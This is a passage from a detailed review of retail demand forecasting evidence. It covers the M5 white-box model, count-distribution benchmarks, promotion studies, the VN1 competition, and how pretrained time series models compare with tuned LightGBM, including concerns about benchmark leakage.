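Sales from Saturday onward are unknown when the forecast is made, so the model simulates them. It draws a random number of tins for Saturday from the negative binomial, updates the level as if those tins had been sold, draws a number for Sunday, and continues to day 28. Expected sales for Sunday are 2.21 tins on a path that starts with 5 tins sold on Saturday, and 1.73 on a path that starts with none. De Rezende and colleagues simulated 10,000 paths for each product in each store and read the nine quantiles for each day from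 the results. They found that more paths made little difference.

The paths contain more information than the nine daily quantiles. If a delivery has to last three days, a retailer can add up the three days within each path and take the quantile of the totals. Adding the three daily quantiles instead would usually give too high a figure, as with the ten stores.

### Results and limits of the white-box entry

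The table shows the model's scores at six of the 12 levels and its margins over the benchmarks.

| Level | Score (WSPL) | Better than exponential smoothing by | Better than ARIMA by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 0.081 | 42% | 49% |
| Store | 0.119 | 30% | 27% |
| Department in a store | 0.175 | 15% | 13% |
| Product, all stores | 0.304 | 2% | 6% |
| Product in a state | 0.274 | 7% | 8% |
| Product in a store | 0.264 | 12% | 13% |

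The overall winner's score was about 5% lower than this model's, but no entry beat the model at product-store level, so the winner's lead must have come from the other 11 levels. De Rezende and colleagues think a more flexible distribution would have done better on the higher totals. Lokad, a company that sells forecasting software, had employed all four members of the team. In the lecture *Number One at the SKU Level in the M5 Forecasting Competition*, its chief executive, Joannes Vermorel, suspects one or two extra parameters would have been enough, but Lokad did not test this.

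The team forecast a product's sales across a state or the whole chain by adding up simulated store paths as if the stores were independent, which may be another cause of the small margins at these levels. If ten stores each have a sales variance of 4, their total has a standard deviation of 6.3 when sales are independent. A correlation of only 0.1 between each pair of stores raises it to 8.7, so a range simulated under independence would be too narrow.

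Each product has its own level, α and θ, but its calendar multipliers come from the sales of its whole department in that store. The model is easy to inspect and has a rigid form, but it learns partly from other series, so its result does not show that fitting each series separately is enough. The shared multipliers may have been important. De Rezende and colleagues built on an earlier model that also combined exponential smoothing with the negative binomial but had no multipliers. That model had performed poorly in a test by Kolassa, and they say the lack of such factors could explain why. They did not remove the multipliers from their own model to measure the effect.

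Another retailer could not simply run the same model on its own data. The team chose the multipliers based on their supply chain experience and had no time to try many alternatives. They left out prices and empty shelves, which matter more at a retailer with frequent promotions than at Walmart. The model also cannot forecast sales of a product with no sales history. All the evidence for its accuracy comes from one retailer and one 28-day period.

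The team's links to Lokad are a reason for more caution about the practical claims, though they could not have affected the score, since Kaggle ranked everyone by the same rule. De Rezende and colleagues call the model ready for production and believe it is orders of magnitude leaner than entries of similar rank, but give no timings to support this. Vermorel is less positive about the M5 version. Its many separate steps took data scientists a lot of time, and Vermorel suspects that so much custom code would be unreliable in daily use. Lokad now estimates all the parameters in a single optimisation.

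Vermorel also argues that the more sophisticated models in M5 captured no patterns beyond the calendar, the level, its drift and the spread, because otherwise they would have done far better at product-store level. This goes too far, since random variation limits how much any model can gain at that level, and a real pattern might improve the score by only 1%. The winner also did better on the levels above, where patterns are easier to see.

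The ranking at product-store level deserves little weight either. When the organisers ranked entries by their average position across series, the white-box model came third, with no statistically significant difference from the entries in second and fourth place. In a blog post about the result, Lokad describes the top six teams as extremely close and says that, in its experience, even a 5% cut in pinball loss would hardly affect a large retailer's costs. If so, ranking first is worth little money, but a retailer could also choose the readable model without a noticeable loss.

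### Simpler benchmarks for small counts

Beating M5's benchmarks by 12% would mean less if those benchmarks were unsuitable. Kolassa objected that their quantiles came from a normal distribution, and reran the competition with six methods designed for counts, each fitted to one series at a time. Two of these used no model and took quantiles directly from the product's past sales, either on all days or on the same weekday. With 277 past Saturdays, for example, the 97.5% quantile is a number that sales exceeded on about seven of them.

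The other four methods fitted a distribution to the entire history. Two of them were *zero-inflated*, meaning they add an extra chance of zero sales. The table compares all six methods with the white-box model and the original benchmarks, whose approximate scores were calculated from the white-box model's margins.

| Method | Product in a store | Total sales |
|---|---|---|
| White-box model | 0.264 | 0.081 |
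| Exponential smoothing | 0.300 | 0.140 |
| ARIMA | 0.303 | 0.159 |
| Past quantiles by weekday | 0.310 | 0.507 |
| Past quantiles, all days | 0.312 | 0.501 |
| Zero-inflated negative binomial | 0.312 | 3.034 |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | 0.327 | 1.074 |
| Negative binomial* | 0.349 | 3.034 |
| Poisson | 0.360 | 1.074 |

*For series that vary no more than a Poisson distribution allows, Kolassa used a related distribution, the Conway-Maxwell-Poisson.

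At product-store level, the weekday quantiles beat every fitted count distribution and came close to the top 50 entries, but their error was still 17% higher than the white-box model's. They were much worse on total sales, because the quantiles for a Saturday, for example, are based on all past Saturdays, including those from years when Walmart sold less. The negative binomial's very large errors on totals may come from numerical problems, which Kolassa did not investigate.

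Kolassa was surprised that ARIMA did better than the count methods despite its unsuitable normal distribution. This is probably because ARIMA follows recent changes in sales, whereas the count methods treat all five years alike. If a product used to sell 5 units a day and now sells 1, a distribution fitted to the whole history is too high and too wide. None of the benchmarks combined exponential smoothing with a count distribution, so the comparison does not show how much of the white-box model's advantage came from that combination and how much from its multipliers.

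Later experiments on the same data support the idea that tracking the level of sales matters more than the choice of count distribution. Ziel fitted linear regressions to groups of similar products, using recent sales, weekdays, and product and store labels. At product-store level, the regressions beat ARIMA by 8.1% with a Poisson distribution and by 8.4% with a negative binomial. Both distributions had lost to ARIMA in Kolassa's test, where expected sales did not follow recent changes.

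Long, Bui and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees*, found the Poisson distribution more accurate than the negative binomial at product-store level. They forecast each product's total sales across the ten stores from its last 100 days of sales, using either LightGBM or a pooled linear regression, and split the total among the stores according to their past shares. With a Poisson distribution, these forecasts would have placed in M5's top 50 at product-store level. Long and colleagues attribute the negative binomial's worse results to its variance, which they had calculated from more than five years of sales. De Rezende's team avoided this problem by estimating θ from the difference between each day's sales and a forecast that adjusted to the current sales level, so old changes in demand did not count as randomness.

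When Ziel let software choose the best-fitting distribution for each group of products, the gain over ARIMA rose to 10.5%, close to the gain of roughly 12% achieved by the best M5 entries. The regressions used no data on prices, holidays or food benefits. Ziel ran them after the competition, when the test sales were public, so their results are not strictly comparable with those of the entrants. The results still suggest that a linear model trained on many series can achieve most of the improvement in product-store quantiles without trees or neural networks.

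## Tests on other retailers' data

All of M5's evidence comes from ten Walmart stores, and Walmart runs few promotions. Tests at retailers with more promotions have found larger gains over exponential smoothing, even for single products in single stores. But in the most informative test, a linear regression with price and promotion data achieved about four fifths of the gain, and tree models added only a few per cent. Trees have usually beaten neural networks on sparse store data, but by how much is uncertain.

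### How representative M5 is

Walmart keeps its prices consistently low instead of relying on special offers. Kolassa argues that this makes it unlike most retailers and helps exponential smoothing, which can't account for upcoming promotions. Promotions also come in many forms. At one European store whose data Kolassa plots, the best-selling promotions for bottled water were not the ones with the deepest price cuts, so a model given only the price would have missed part of the effect.

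If Kolassa is right, a retailer with frequent promotions could improve on exponential smoothing by more than the M5 results indicate. Kolassa bases this argument on experience with retailers, not on a measurement.

Theodorou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. The team, including M5's three organisers, compared Walmart's 30,490 product-store series with 174,654 from Favorita, the grocery chain in Ecuador, and 7,248 from a large Greek supermarket chain. Both other chains rely on promotions and discounts. The Greek series record sales by warehouse and run until May 2020, so they include the first pandemic lockdown.

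Theodorou and colleagues described each series by 42 features, such as its share of zeros, its trend and its regular cycles. They used an algorithm to place series with similar features close together on a two-dimensional map, then divided the map into 900 squares. Only 2.5% of Favorita's series and 0.4% of the Greek chain's fell in squares with no Walmart series.

A single Walmart series is enough to cover a square, however many series from another chain fall there. The test therefore shows that nearly every sales pattern at the other two chains also occurs somewhere in M5, but not that it occurs equally often. The mix of patterns was in fact quite different:

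| Sales pattern | Walmart (M5) | Greek chain | Favorita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short gaps between sales, steady amounts | 7% | 11% | 23% |
| Short gaps, varying amounts | 3% | 18% | 21% |
| Long gaps, steady amounts | 73% | 30% | 25% |
| Long gaps, varying amounts | 17% | 42% | 31% |

The amounts sold vary a lot in 20% of Walmart's series, 60% of the Greek chain's and 52% of Favorita's. Promotions would produce this kind of variation, which fits Kolassa's argument, although other differences between the chains could also explain the gap. Because the mix of series differs, a method's average score could differ between chains even if it forecast each kind of series equally well at every chain.

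The comparison also left out explanatory variables, as Theodorou and colleagues acknowledge. Two products can have equally irregular sales even though one product's peaks follow planned promotions and the other's are random. A model with promotion data can predict the planned peaks but not the random ones, so the most accurate method may differ even when sales patterns are similar. Bojer and Meldgaard had already found that Favorita's series closely resembled those from Walmart's stormy weather contest, with little trend and a lot of noise, but they too compared only the sales figures. To find out whether M5's results hold for other retailers, researchers have to run the methods on those retailers' data.

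### Promotions and special days

Ma and Fildes (2020), in *Retail sales forecasting with meta-learning*, tested models on weekly sales from 100 American stores in six categories, including milk, beer and laundry detergent. The data recorded price cuts, displays and advertised offers, and about 20% of the weeks tested had a price cut of more than 5%. Each model trained on 48 weeks of sales and forecast the next seven. Ma and Fildes repeated the test over five successive seven-week periods, which gave 36,194 series to score, counting a product again in each period.

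Each method's score is the geometric mean, across all series, of its average absolute error divided by that of exponential smoothing. A score of 0.85 means the method's error was typically 15% lower than that of exponential smoothing. The table shows the best version of each method.

| Method | Trained on | Price and promotion data | Error relative to exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | One series | No | 1.000 |
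| Support vector regression (non-linear) | One series | Yes | 0.907 |
| ARIMA | One series | Yes | 0.902 |
| Linear regression | One series | Yes | 0.869 |
| Linear regression | All series | Yes | 0.867 |
| Gradient boosting (XGBoost) | All series | Yes | 0.847 |
| Random forest | All series | Yes | 0.837 |

A linear regression fitted to each series separately reduced the error by 13%, about four fifths of the 16% reduction from the random forest, the best method. Pooling the series gave the regression almost no further gain. When all three methods used the same kind of data and pooled training, the error was 2.3% lower with gradient boosting than with linear regression, and 3.5% lower with the random forest.

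This separates the possible causes of a gain better than M5's comparison of LightGBM with ES_bu does. It doesn't separate them perfectly, because the regression also uses past sales differently from exponential smoothing. Even so, ARIMA with promotion data, another local statistical method, gained 10%.

Ma and Fildes also scored weeks with and without promotions separately. Their ratios imply that gradient boosting's error was about 20% lower than exponential smoothing's in promotion weeks and 16% lower in other weeks. (These are geometric means over different sets of weeks, so the overall figure of 15% need not lie between them.)

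A promotion can also distort the forecasts that follow it, which may explain the gain in ordinary weeks. Suppose a product normally sells 20 units a week and sells 60 during a promotion. With a smoothing weight of 0.2, exponential smoothing raises its level to 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 28, so its forecast for the next ordinary week is 40% too high. If shoppers stocked up and now buy less than usual, the error is even larger. A model with promotion data can attribute the extra 40 units to the promotion and leave its baseline unchanged.

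All these gains are for single products in single stores. At that level, the best M5 entries beat ES_bu by only 3% to 4%. Promotions are probably one reason for the difference, but the sales were also easier to predict. The products sold an average of about 23 units a week, or 3.3 a day. If purchases arrive at random, weekly sales at that rate typically vary by about 21%, and daily sales by about 55%. Random variation therefore hides much less of a promotion's effect in weekly data than in M5's daily data. Ma and Fildes also excluded series with gaps, because they could not tell whether the product was out of stock or nobody had wanted it. Their results therefore do not apply to slow-selling products.

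Statistical methods can gain a similar amount from promotion data without machine learning. Ramos, Oliveira and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Seasonal Sales with Many Drivers*, forecast weekly sales of 988 products in one large Portuguese supermarket, up to 13 weeks ahead, from 22 starting weeks. Adding 43 variables for prices, promotions, holidays and the end of the month reduced the error by about 10%. Exponential smoothing with these variables beat every model without them, and ARIMA and regression with the variables did better still.

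With 43 variables and at most 160 weeks of sales, an ordinary regression would fit a lot of noise. Ramos and colleagues tried two remedies. *Principal component analysis* merges variables that tend to change together into fewer variables. *Ridge regression* keeps all the variables but penalises large coefficients, which pulls every estimated effect towards zero. Ridge regression ranked first overall and in ordinary weeks, while ARIMA with the merged variables did best in promotion weeks. Ramos and colleagues think ridge regression shrinks the effects of promotions too much. For example, if a promotion doubles sales, ridge regression might estimate an increase of only 70%.

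Ramos and colleagues did not test trees or neural networks, so their results can't show whether either would have done better. The results do suggest that exponential smoothing on past sales alone is a weak benchmark for a supermarket with frequent promotions.

The advantage of trees also seems to depend on the data they receive. In *Simplifying tree-based methods for retail sales forecasting with explanatory variables*, Wellens, Boute and Udenio (2024) found that fairly simple tree models could substantially outperform traditional methods on 4,523 products from a Belgian retailer. They used Shapley values to divide the forecasts among the inputs that contributed to them. The trees' advantage depended on explanatory variables, such as promotions and national events, and on extra work to prepare the inputs. They report that their findings also held on M5's data.

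Special days such as Easter cause some of the same problems as promotions. Huber and Stuckenschmidt (2020), in *Daily retail demand forecasting using machine learning*, studied a bakery chain and stressed that demand on these days follows very different patterns than on regular days. A single shop provides data on only one Easter a year, so training on many shops could help more at Easter than on an ordinary Tuesday.

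### Short histories and pooled training

Ma and Fildes also found that pooled models benefited more from added complexity than local models, which are fitted to one series at a time. Among the local models, support vector regression had a 4% higher error than linear regression, probably because 48 weeks of sales are too few to fit a non-linear model well. The local regression did better with one past week of sales as input than with three, while the pooled regression did better with seven than with three. Ma and Fildes recommend keeping local models simple and making pooled models more complex, which agrees with Montero-Manso and Hyndman's theory that pooled data can support a more flexible model.

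They also conclude that machine learning beats linear methods only when it learns from many series. Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks, because one of the pooled machine learning methods was a neural network with a linear activation function. Its units pass on their weighted sums unchanged, so it can only produce linear forecasts, however many units it has. It scored 0.860, better than the pooled regression. If it counts as a linear method, gradient boosting's lead over the best linear method falls to 1.5% and the random forest's to 2.7%.

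For products that a store had not sold in the earlier periods, gradient boosting's error was about 14% lower than exponential smoothing's, compared with 16% for established products. But even these newer products had 48 weeks of sales, so the test does not cover product launches. Fildes and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well any method forecasts new products.

Exponential smoothing had the highest average error of the nine methods that Ma and Fildes chose for their final experiment, yet it was the most accurate method on more series than any other. This suggests that including a local model in an average with pooled models can improve the forecasts, although, as with similar counts in M5, it doesn't show that exponential smoothing is the best choice for those series.

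To test this, Ma and Fildes trained a *meta-learner*, a neural network that uses a product's past sales and promotions to weight each of the nine forecasts. The second-placed M4 entry worked similarly. The table compares several ways of using the forecasts against using gradient boosting for every product.

| Way of using the forecasts | Error compared with gradient boosting |
|---|---|
| Meta-learner weights local and pooled models | 3.2% lower |
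| Meta-learner weights pooled models only | 1.8% lower |
| Plain average of the nine forecasts | 1.4% lower |
| Meta-learner weights local models only | 0.5% lower |
| Meta-learner picks one model per product | 5.0% higher |

A plain average of the models' forecasts was more accurate than using gradient boosting for every product, but picking the best model for each product was less accurate. A retailer that doesn't know which method suits a product will therefore probably get more accurate forecasts by averaging than by choosing one. The meta-learner's gain was larger in promotion weeks (5%) than in other weeks (1.6%), and ranged across categories from 1.4% for beer to 5.3% for milk.

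### Trees and neural networks on sparse sales

*Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (Hobor, Brčić and colleagues, 2025; published in a journal in 2026) tested tree-based models and neural networks on much sparser data. It used 46,841 daily sales series for hygiene products from 446 stores of a retailer in Southeast Europe. The average series covered 727 days, 492 of them without a sale. The inputs included promotions, holidays, pension days and the prices of competitors within a kilometre.

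Hobor and colleagues tested XGBoost, LightGBM and three neural networks: N-BEATS, its successor N-HiTS, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer, which can combine past sales with known future events. Each method forecast daily sales over a 26-week test period, and the researchers scored the weekly totals. They also tried filling gaps in the training data with estimates from another neural network. The table gives the root mean squared error in units, where lower is better.

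| Model | One model per product group | One model for all products | Per group, gaps filled | All products, gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 4.83 | 5.05 | 6.03 | 6.11 |
| LightGBM | 4.85 | 4.95 | 10.76 | 7.93 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 7.77 | 14.06 | 15.58 | 7.13 |
| N-HiTS | 12.76 | 13.74 | 16.35 | 7.79 |
| N-BEATS | 13.63 | 13.74 | 15.36 | 7.85 |

XGBoost beat all three networks in every setting. The models for single product groups, which Hobor and colleagues call "local", were global in the usual sense of the term, since there were 27 groups and each model was trained on about 1,700 series on average. Splitting the products by group reduced XGBoost's error by 4% and LightGBM's by 2%, about as much as Nasios and Vogklis gained by splitting M5's data by store.

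The size of the trees' lead over the networks is much less certain. The tree models forecast each day using actual sales up to the day before, whereas the networks forecast all 182 days at once. XGBoost's error of 4.83 is therefore for forecasts made one day ahead, not 26 weeks ahead. A retailer placing orders for next month would not have the daily sales those forecasts relied on. To check whether this had put the networks at a disadvantage, Hobor and colleagues gave them daily updates too, and report that the networks did no better. They do not report a test in which the trees forecast all 26 weeks in advance.

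The networks' results were also erratic. Training on all products nearly doubled the Temporal Fusion Transformer's error with the original data, but cut it by more than half with the gaps filled. When trained on all products with the original data, N-BEATS and N-HiTS had identical scores on all eight accuracy and bias measures, even though they are different networks. This could be a copying error, or both networks may have failed in the same way. To save computing time, Hobor and colleagues tuned the models on a random 10% of the data, which may not have been enough for the networks.

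Networks did much better in the Favorita contest and in M5, where skilled entrants had time to tune them. The results from Southeast Europe therefore support the claim that trees are easier to get working on sparse data more strongly than the claim that networks cannot forecast such data.

The amount and density of the data may also matter. Hobor and colleagues cite Zalando, an online fashion retailer, where a neural network's forecast error fell steadily as the training data grew. They saw no such benefit from extra data themselves, which they attribute to having less data and sparser sales. An online retailer's central warehouse combines demand that a supermarket chain has to forecast separately for hundreds of shops.

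### The VN1 competition

The supply chain consultant Nicolas Vandeput ran VN1, a competition to forecast online sales, in September and October 2024. More than 250 individuals and teams forecast 13 weeks of sales for over 15,000 combinations of product and location. After a practice phase, each could submit only one set of forecasts and saw no score until the deadline, so entrants couldn't adjust their final forecasts to a leaderboard.

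VN1 scored forecasts by adding the total absolute error to the size of the overall bias, both as percentages of total sales. If two products each sell 100 units and the forecasts are 90 and 120, the absolute errors total 30 units, or 15% of sales. The forecasts are 10 units too high overall, a bias of 5%, so the score is 20%, or 0.20. When many weeks have no sales, absolute error alone can favor forecasts that are too low, and the bias term discourages this. A forecast of zero for everything would score 2.00.

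The practitioner journal Foresight (2025) reports that LightGBM and combinations of models did well, but that surprisingly few entrants beat a no-change forecast. As in M5, using machine learning did not guarantee beating a simple benchmark. *VN1 Forecasting Competition*, a page by the forecasting software company Nixtla, lists scores from 0.4637 for the winner to 0.4808 for fifth place. The winner was less than 4% ahead of fifth place over a single 13-week period, so their order could easily have been different in another quarter.

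The no-change forecast is also easy to beat, so it is a weak benchmark for the winners. VN1 is good evidence that many people build poor forecasting models, but it is hard to tell how much the best entries gained from machine learning without a score for well-tuned exponential smoothing.

### When a weak benchmark decides the result

Banh, Nguyen and Hoang (2026), in *Bridging Deep Learning and Integer Linear Programming*, compared two neural networks, N-BEATS and N-HiTS, with one statistical method, MSTL, which splits a series into a trend, one or more seasonal cycles and a remainder. They combined 180,519 retail transactions into one weekly series, trained the models on 158 weeks and tested them on the next four. MSTL's forecasts missed by an average of 371 units a week, while both networks missed by about 86. They conclude that the networks are better at capturing complex retail demand.

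A simpler explanation may be that MSTL forecast unusually badly. N-BEATS predicted sales of about 480 units a week, so an average miss of 371 is very large, especially for total sales, which are usually the easiest to predict. Perhaps MSTL continued an old trend or seasonal pattern that no longer applied. The networks used the last eight weeks of sales, so they could adapt to a recent change, but simple exponential smoothing would have adapted too. Without a no-change forecast for comparison, which would have taken minutes to add, nobody can tell whether the networks forecast well or MSTL just did badly.

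The size of XGBoost's advantage in Hobor and colleagues' study also depends on the benchmark. Its error was 4.83, compared with 12.02 for a forecast of plain average sales, 26.03 for exponential smoothing, 27.13 for Theta and 34.97 for Croston's method with the Syntetos-Boylan correction. XGBoost's error was therefore less than a fifth of that for exponential smoothing, but about two-fifths of that for the plain average. The plain average also beat N-BEATS and N-HiTS when they trained on the original data.

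Croston's method had nearly three times the error of the plain average, which is strange because both forecast a constant rate of sales. This suggests a problem with how Hobor and colleagues applied the statistical methods. They also do not say whether these methods received each day's sales before forecasting the next, as XGBoost did. If the methods did not, XGBoost had up to 26 weeks of more recent data. The study is therefore poor evidence on how trees compare with well-tuned statistical methods, even on sparse data.

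Weak benchmarks may distort the published evidence as a whole. Ma and Fildes note that most published retail studies found non-linear models more accurate than linear regression, but they suspect that publication bias and poor testing have exaggerated the advantage. In their earlier review, Fildes and colleagues found little convincing evidence for many of the proposed complex methods, although some elaborate econometric regression models had beaten all the simpler alternatives.

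### Judging whether a comparison is fair

A fair test compares the new model with at least a naive forecast and a suitable statistical method tuned as carefully as the new model. If the new model uses promotion data, at least one statistical model should too. The table shows how four of the studies do on these checks and two others.

| Data | Statistical methods | Did they use promotion data? | Test periods | Products out of stock |
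|---|---|---|---|---|
| American stores, weekly | Exponential smoothing, ARIMA, regression | All except exponential smoothing | 5 of 7 weeks | No stock records; series with gaps excluded |
| Portuguese supermarket, weekly | Exponential smoothing, ARIMA, ridge regression | Tested with and without | 22 overlapping periods of up to 13 weeks | No treatment described |
| Southeast European chain, daily | Average, exponential smoothing, Theta, Croston | No | 1 of 26 weeks | Unavailable products removed |
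| Total of retail transactions, weekly | MSTL | No, and neither did the networks | 1 of 4 weeks | No treatment described |

The American study meets most of these conditions, but it covers only products that sell every week. The Portuguese study tests its statistical methods fairly but includes no machine learning methods for comparison. Only one of these four studies tests both kinds of method on sparse sales, where most shelf orders are small, and it uses poorly performing benchmarks and a single test period.

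Testing on several periods matters because a method can do well in one by luck, as M5's unstable rankings showed. Overlapping periods provide less evidence than the same number of separate ones. The 22 Portuguese test periods overlap so much that they cover 34 different weeks, about as many as the 35 covered by the five American ones.

Stockouts can make a worse forecast of demand score better in a test. Suppose customers want 5 units every day, but the shelf is empty on one day in five, so the store records sales of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0. The correct forecast of demand, 5 units a day, has a total squared error of 25, while a forecast of 4, the average of the recorded sales, has a total of 20. Unless the researchers remove the empty day or correct for it, the forecast of 4 will score better, even though a store that stocked to it would run short again.

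## Pretrained models and automated model building

Unlike exponential smoothing and LightGBM, a *pretrained forecasting model* (also called a time series foundation model) does not have to be fitted to a retailer's own sales. Its developers train a large neural network once, on many series from many fields, and a retailer can then feed in a product's sales history and get a forecast straight away. This weakens the argument that complex models need too much expert labour. The best independent evidence on retail sales still favours tuned LightGBM, but it does not cover the newest pretrained models.

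### How a pretrained model makes a forecast

Most pretrained models are transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. The first version of Amazon's Chronos converted each value into a token, as a language model does with pieces of words, and predicted tokens one at a time. Newer versions work on *patches*, which are short runs of consecutive values (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025, *Chronos-2*).

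Suppose a store wants a 28-day forecast for a shampoo and has 512 days of sales. Chronos-2 first rescales every value:

scaled value = sinh⁻¹((sales − mean) ÷ standard deviation)

The inverse hyperbolic sine, sinh⁻¹, behaves like a logarithm for large values. If daily sales have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, a day with 10 sales becomes 1.8 and a promotion day with 44 sales becomes 3.7, so one extreme day does not dominate the rest. Chronos-2 then cuts the history into 32 patches of 16 days and adds two patches for the future, with the unknown sales marked as missing. A small network turns each patch into a list of numbers. *Attention* layers then repeatedly update each list with a weighted mix of the others, using weights that depend on the patches' contents. The output for each future day is 21 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, converted back to units sold.

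During training, the developers adjust the network's 120 million weights to reduce the pinball loss of its forecasts. The weights then stay fixed. Forecasting a new series without changing them is called *zero-shot* forecasting.

### Adding prices and promotions

Most pretrained models use only past sales, but Chronos-2 can also use prices and promotions. For the shampoo, it would take sales, price and a promotion marker as a group of three series, with the planned prices and promotions filled in for the coming weeks. A second kind of attention layer shares information among the series in a group. If sales tripled during past promotions, the model can raise its forecast for the next one without anyone fitting a coefficient. Real data for training a network to do this are scarce, so Ansari and colleagues generated random series and linked them with random formulas, some with immediate effects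 and some with delayed ones.

Google's TimesFM 2.5 instead fits a linear regression of sales on the planned variables and uses the pretrained network to forecast what the regression leaves unexplained. This version therefore still needs some fitting to the retailer's data.

In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) found that using explanatory variables that change over time reduced Chronos-2's quantile loss by about 10% on 42 forecasting tasks that included them. Ramos and colleagues found a gain of similar size at a Portuguese supermarket when they added promotion data to statistical methods.

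### Independent results on retail sales

Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, tested several pretrained models that others had built. They forecast sales of each product in each store, 28 days or 8 weeks ahead, and summed these forecasts to get forecasts for the higher levels. They tuned LightGBM for each dataset but used the pretrained models as published. The table shows WRMSSE averaged over all levels, and the Dominick's column averages six product categories.

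| Method | Walmart (M5) | Favorita | Dominick's | Breakfast foods, 77 stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, tuned | 0.697 | 0.448 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| TimesFM 2.5 with planned prices and promotions | 0.982 | 0.501 | 0.685 | 0.482 |
| TimesFM 2.5, past sales only | 0.964 | 0.518 | 0.807 | 0.691 |
| Chronos-Bolt (predecessor of Chronos-2) | 1.184 | 0.595 | 1.046 | 0.722 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer, trained but not tuned | 1.155 | 0.901 | 0.732 | 0.571 |
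| Seasonal naive | 1.146 | 0.662 | 1.153 | 1.038 |

The M5 scores are for November 2015 to February 2016, so they are not comparable with the competition's. Even with planned prices and promotions, TimesFM's error was 41% higher than LightGBM's at Walmart, 14% higher at Dominick's and 12% higher at Favorita, but 2% lower for the breakfast foods. Adding this information reduced TimesFM's error by 15% at Dominick's and 30% for the breakfast foods, but did not help at Walmart, which runs few promotions.

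TimesFM was more useful for single products in single stores. At that level, a plain average of its forecasts and LightGBM's was more accurate than LightGBM alone on eight of the nine datasets (counting each Dominick's category separately). On M5, the averaged forecasts scored 0.839 and LightGBM's scored 0.858, so averaging gave a 2% improvement.

Slow-selling products cause problems when a model's quantiles are turned into a single forecast. On M5, TimesFM's median forecasts added up to far less than total sales, so Iyer and Dabbeeru used its mean forecasts instead. For Chronos-Bolt they averaged the quantiles, which can also underestimate demand. If demand is Poisson with a mean of 0.3 units a day, the nine quantiles from 10% to 90% are seven zeros and two ones. Their average is 0.22, 26% below the true mean. This may explain part of Chronos-Bolt's poor score.

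Timestral 1.0, which Mistral released in October 2026, had the opposite problem. A few extreme upper quantiles dominated its average, and with planned prices and promotions its error on Dominick's painkillers was ten times that of the seasonal naive forecast. Pretrained models also did badly at forecasting Walmart's sales a year ahead. TimesFM scored 1.708 using only past sales, compared with 1.064 for the seasonal naive forecast and 0.839 for LightGBM.

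### Results from benchmark collections

Pretrained models look much better on fev-bench, a collection of 100 tasks. Twenty come from retail, including M5, Favorita, Rossmann and the online grocer Rohlik. Fev-bench and Chronos-2 share several authors. The table gives *skill scores*, the average percentage by which a method reduces the error of a seasonal naive forecast. The last column shows the share of tasks whose data the model's developers had used in training.

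| Method | Skill, point forecasts (MASE) | Skill, quantile forecasts | Tasks used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | 35.5% | 47.3% | 0% |
| TimesFM 2.5 (Google) | 30.2% | 42.2% | 10% |
| TiRex (NX-AI) | 30.0% | 42.6% | 1% |
| Moirai 2.0 (Salesforce) | 27.2% | 39.3% | 28% |
| CatBoost (gradient boosting) | 23.7% | 23.0% | – |
| LightGBM | 21.7% | 21.0% | – |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 20.5% | 32.2% | – |
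| Average of statistical methods | 16.4% | 20.7% | – |
| Exponential smoothing, chosen automatically | 2.3% | −26.8% | – |

These scores imply that Chronos-2's point forecasts had about 18% less error than LightGBM's and 34% less than exponential smoothing's. TimesFM 2.5 had about 11% less error than LightGBM here, although it was less accurate than LightGBM on all nine of Iyer and Dabbeeru's datasets when it used only past sales.

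One reason for the difference is that most of fev-bench's tasks come from other fields, such as energy and cloud computing. Ansari and colleagues examined 17 retail tasks separately and found that Chronos-2 performed much better than the alternatives, but they compared it with only two other pretrained models. Another reason is that Shchur and colleagues applied one automatic recipe for LightGBM to every task, while Iyer and Dabbeeru searched for the best settings on each dataset.

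The error measures differ too. MASE is based on absolute error, which can favour forecasts of zero for slow-selling products. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found an extreme case in rainfall records where about 73% of days were dry. A Chronos model's MASE was 0.6398, exactly the same as for a forecast of zero rain every day. M5's daily sales figures are also mostly zeros, so MASE may barely separate good forecasts from bad ones on M5.

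The exponential smoothing benchmark is also suspiciously weak. Its quantile forecasts were 27% worse than the seasonal naive forecast on fev-bench. On GIFT-Eval, a collection of 97 tasks without explanatory variables, their error was about 7.5 times as large as the seasonal naive forecast's. Errors of that size suggest that the method failed on some series and nobody corrected it. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman (2026) considers poorly implemented or selectively chosen statistical benchmarks a common problem in research on pretrained models. The leading pretrained models performed similarly on GIFT-Eval, with MASE skill scores of 30.2% for Chronos-2, 29.5% for TimesFM 2.5, 27.6% for TiRex and 27.2% for Moirai 2.0.

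New versions appear quickly. In September 2026, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) listed TimesFM-3, two variants of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 as the leaders on fev-bench. These models may forecast retail sales better than the older ones Iyer and Dabbeeru tested. Nixtla's TimeGPT is not in Shchur and colleagues' tables, which cover only models with public implementations.

### Leakage from public datasets

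M5, Favorita and Rossmann have been public for years, so developers may have trained their models on the same sales the models must forecast in a benchmark. This is *direct leakage*. *Indirect leakage* happens when the training data contain related series, such as another store's sales during the same heatwave. Hyndman cites a review of 22 pretrained models, *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025). The models used 401 datasets between them, and only 6% of those datasets had never been part of any model's training data. The review also refers to documented cases in which leakage improved test scores by more than 50%.

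fev-bench asks developers to report any task whose data they trained on, and replaces the model's score on that task with Chronos-Bolt's. When Shchur and colleagues instead dropped the ten affected tasks and left out Moirai 2.0, which had too many affected tasks, the ranking of the other models stayed the same. The rule depends on honest reporting. It also counts only data at the same frequency, so a developer could train on M5's weekly sales and still report no leakage for the daily sales.

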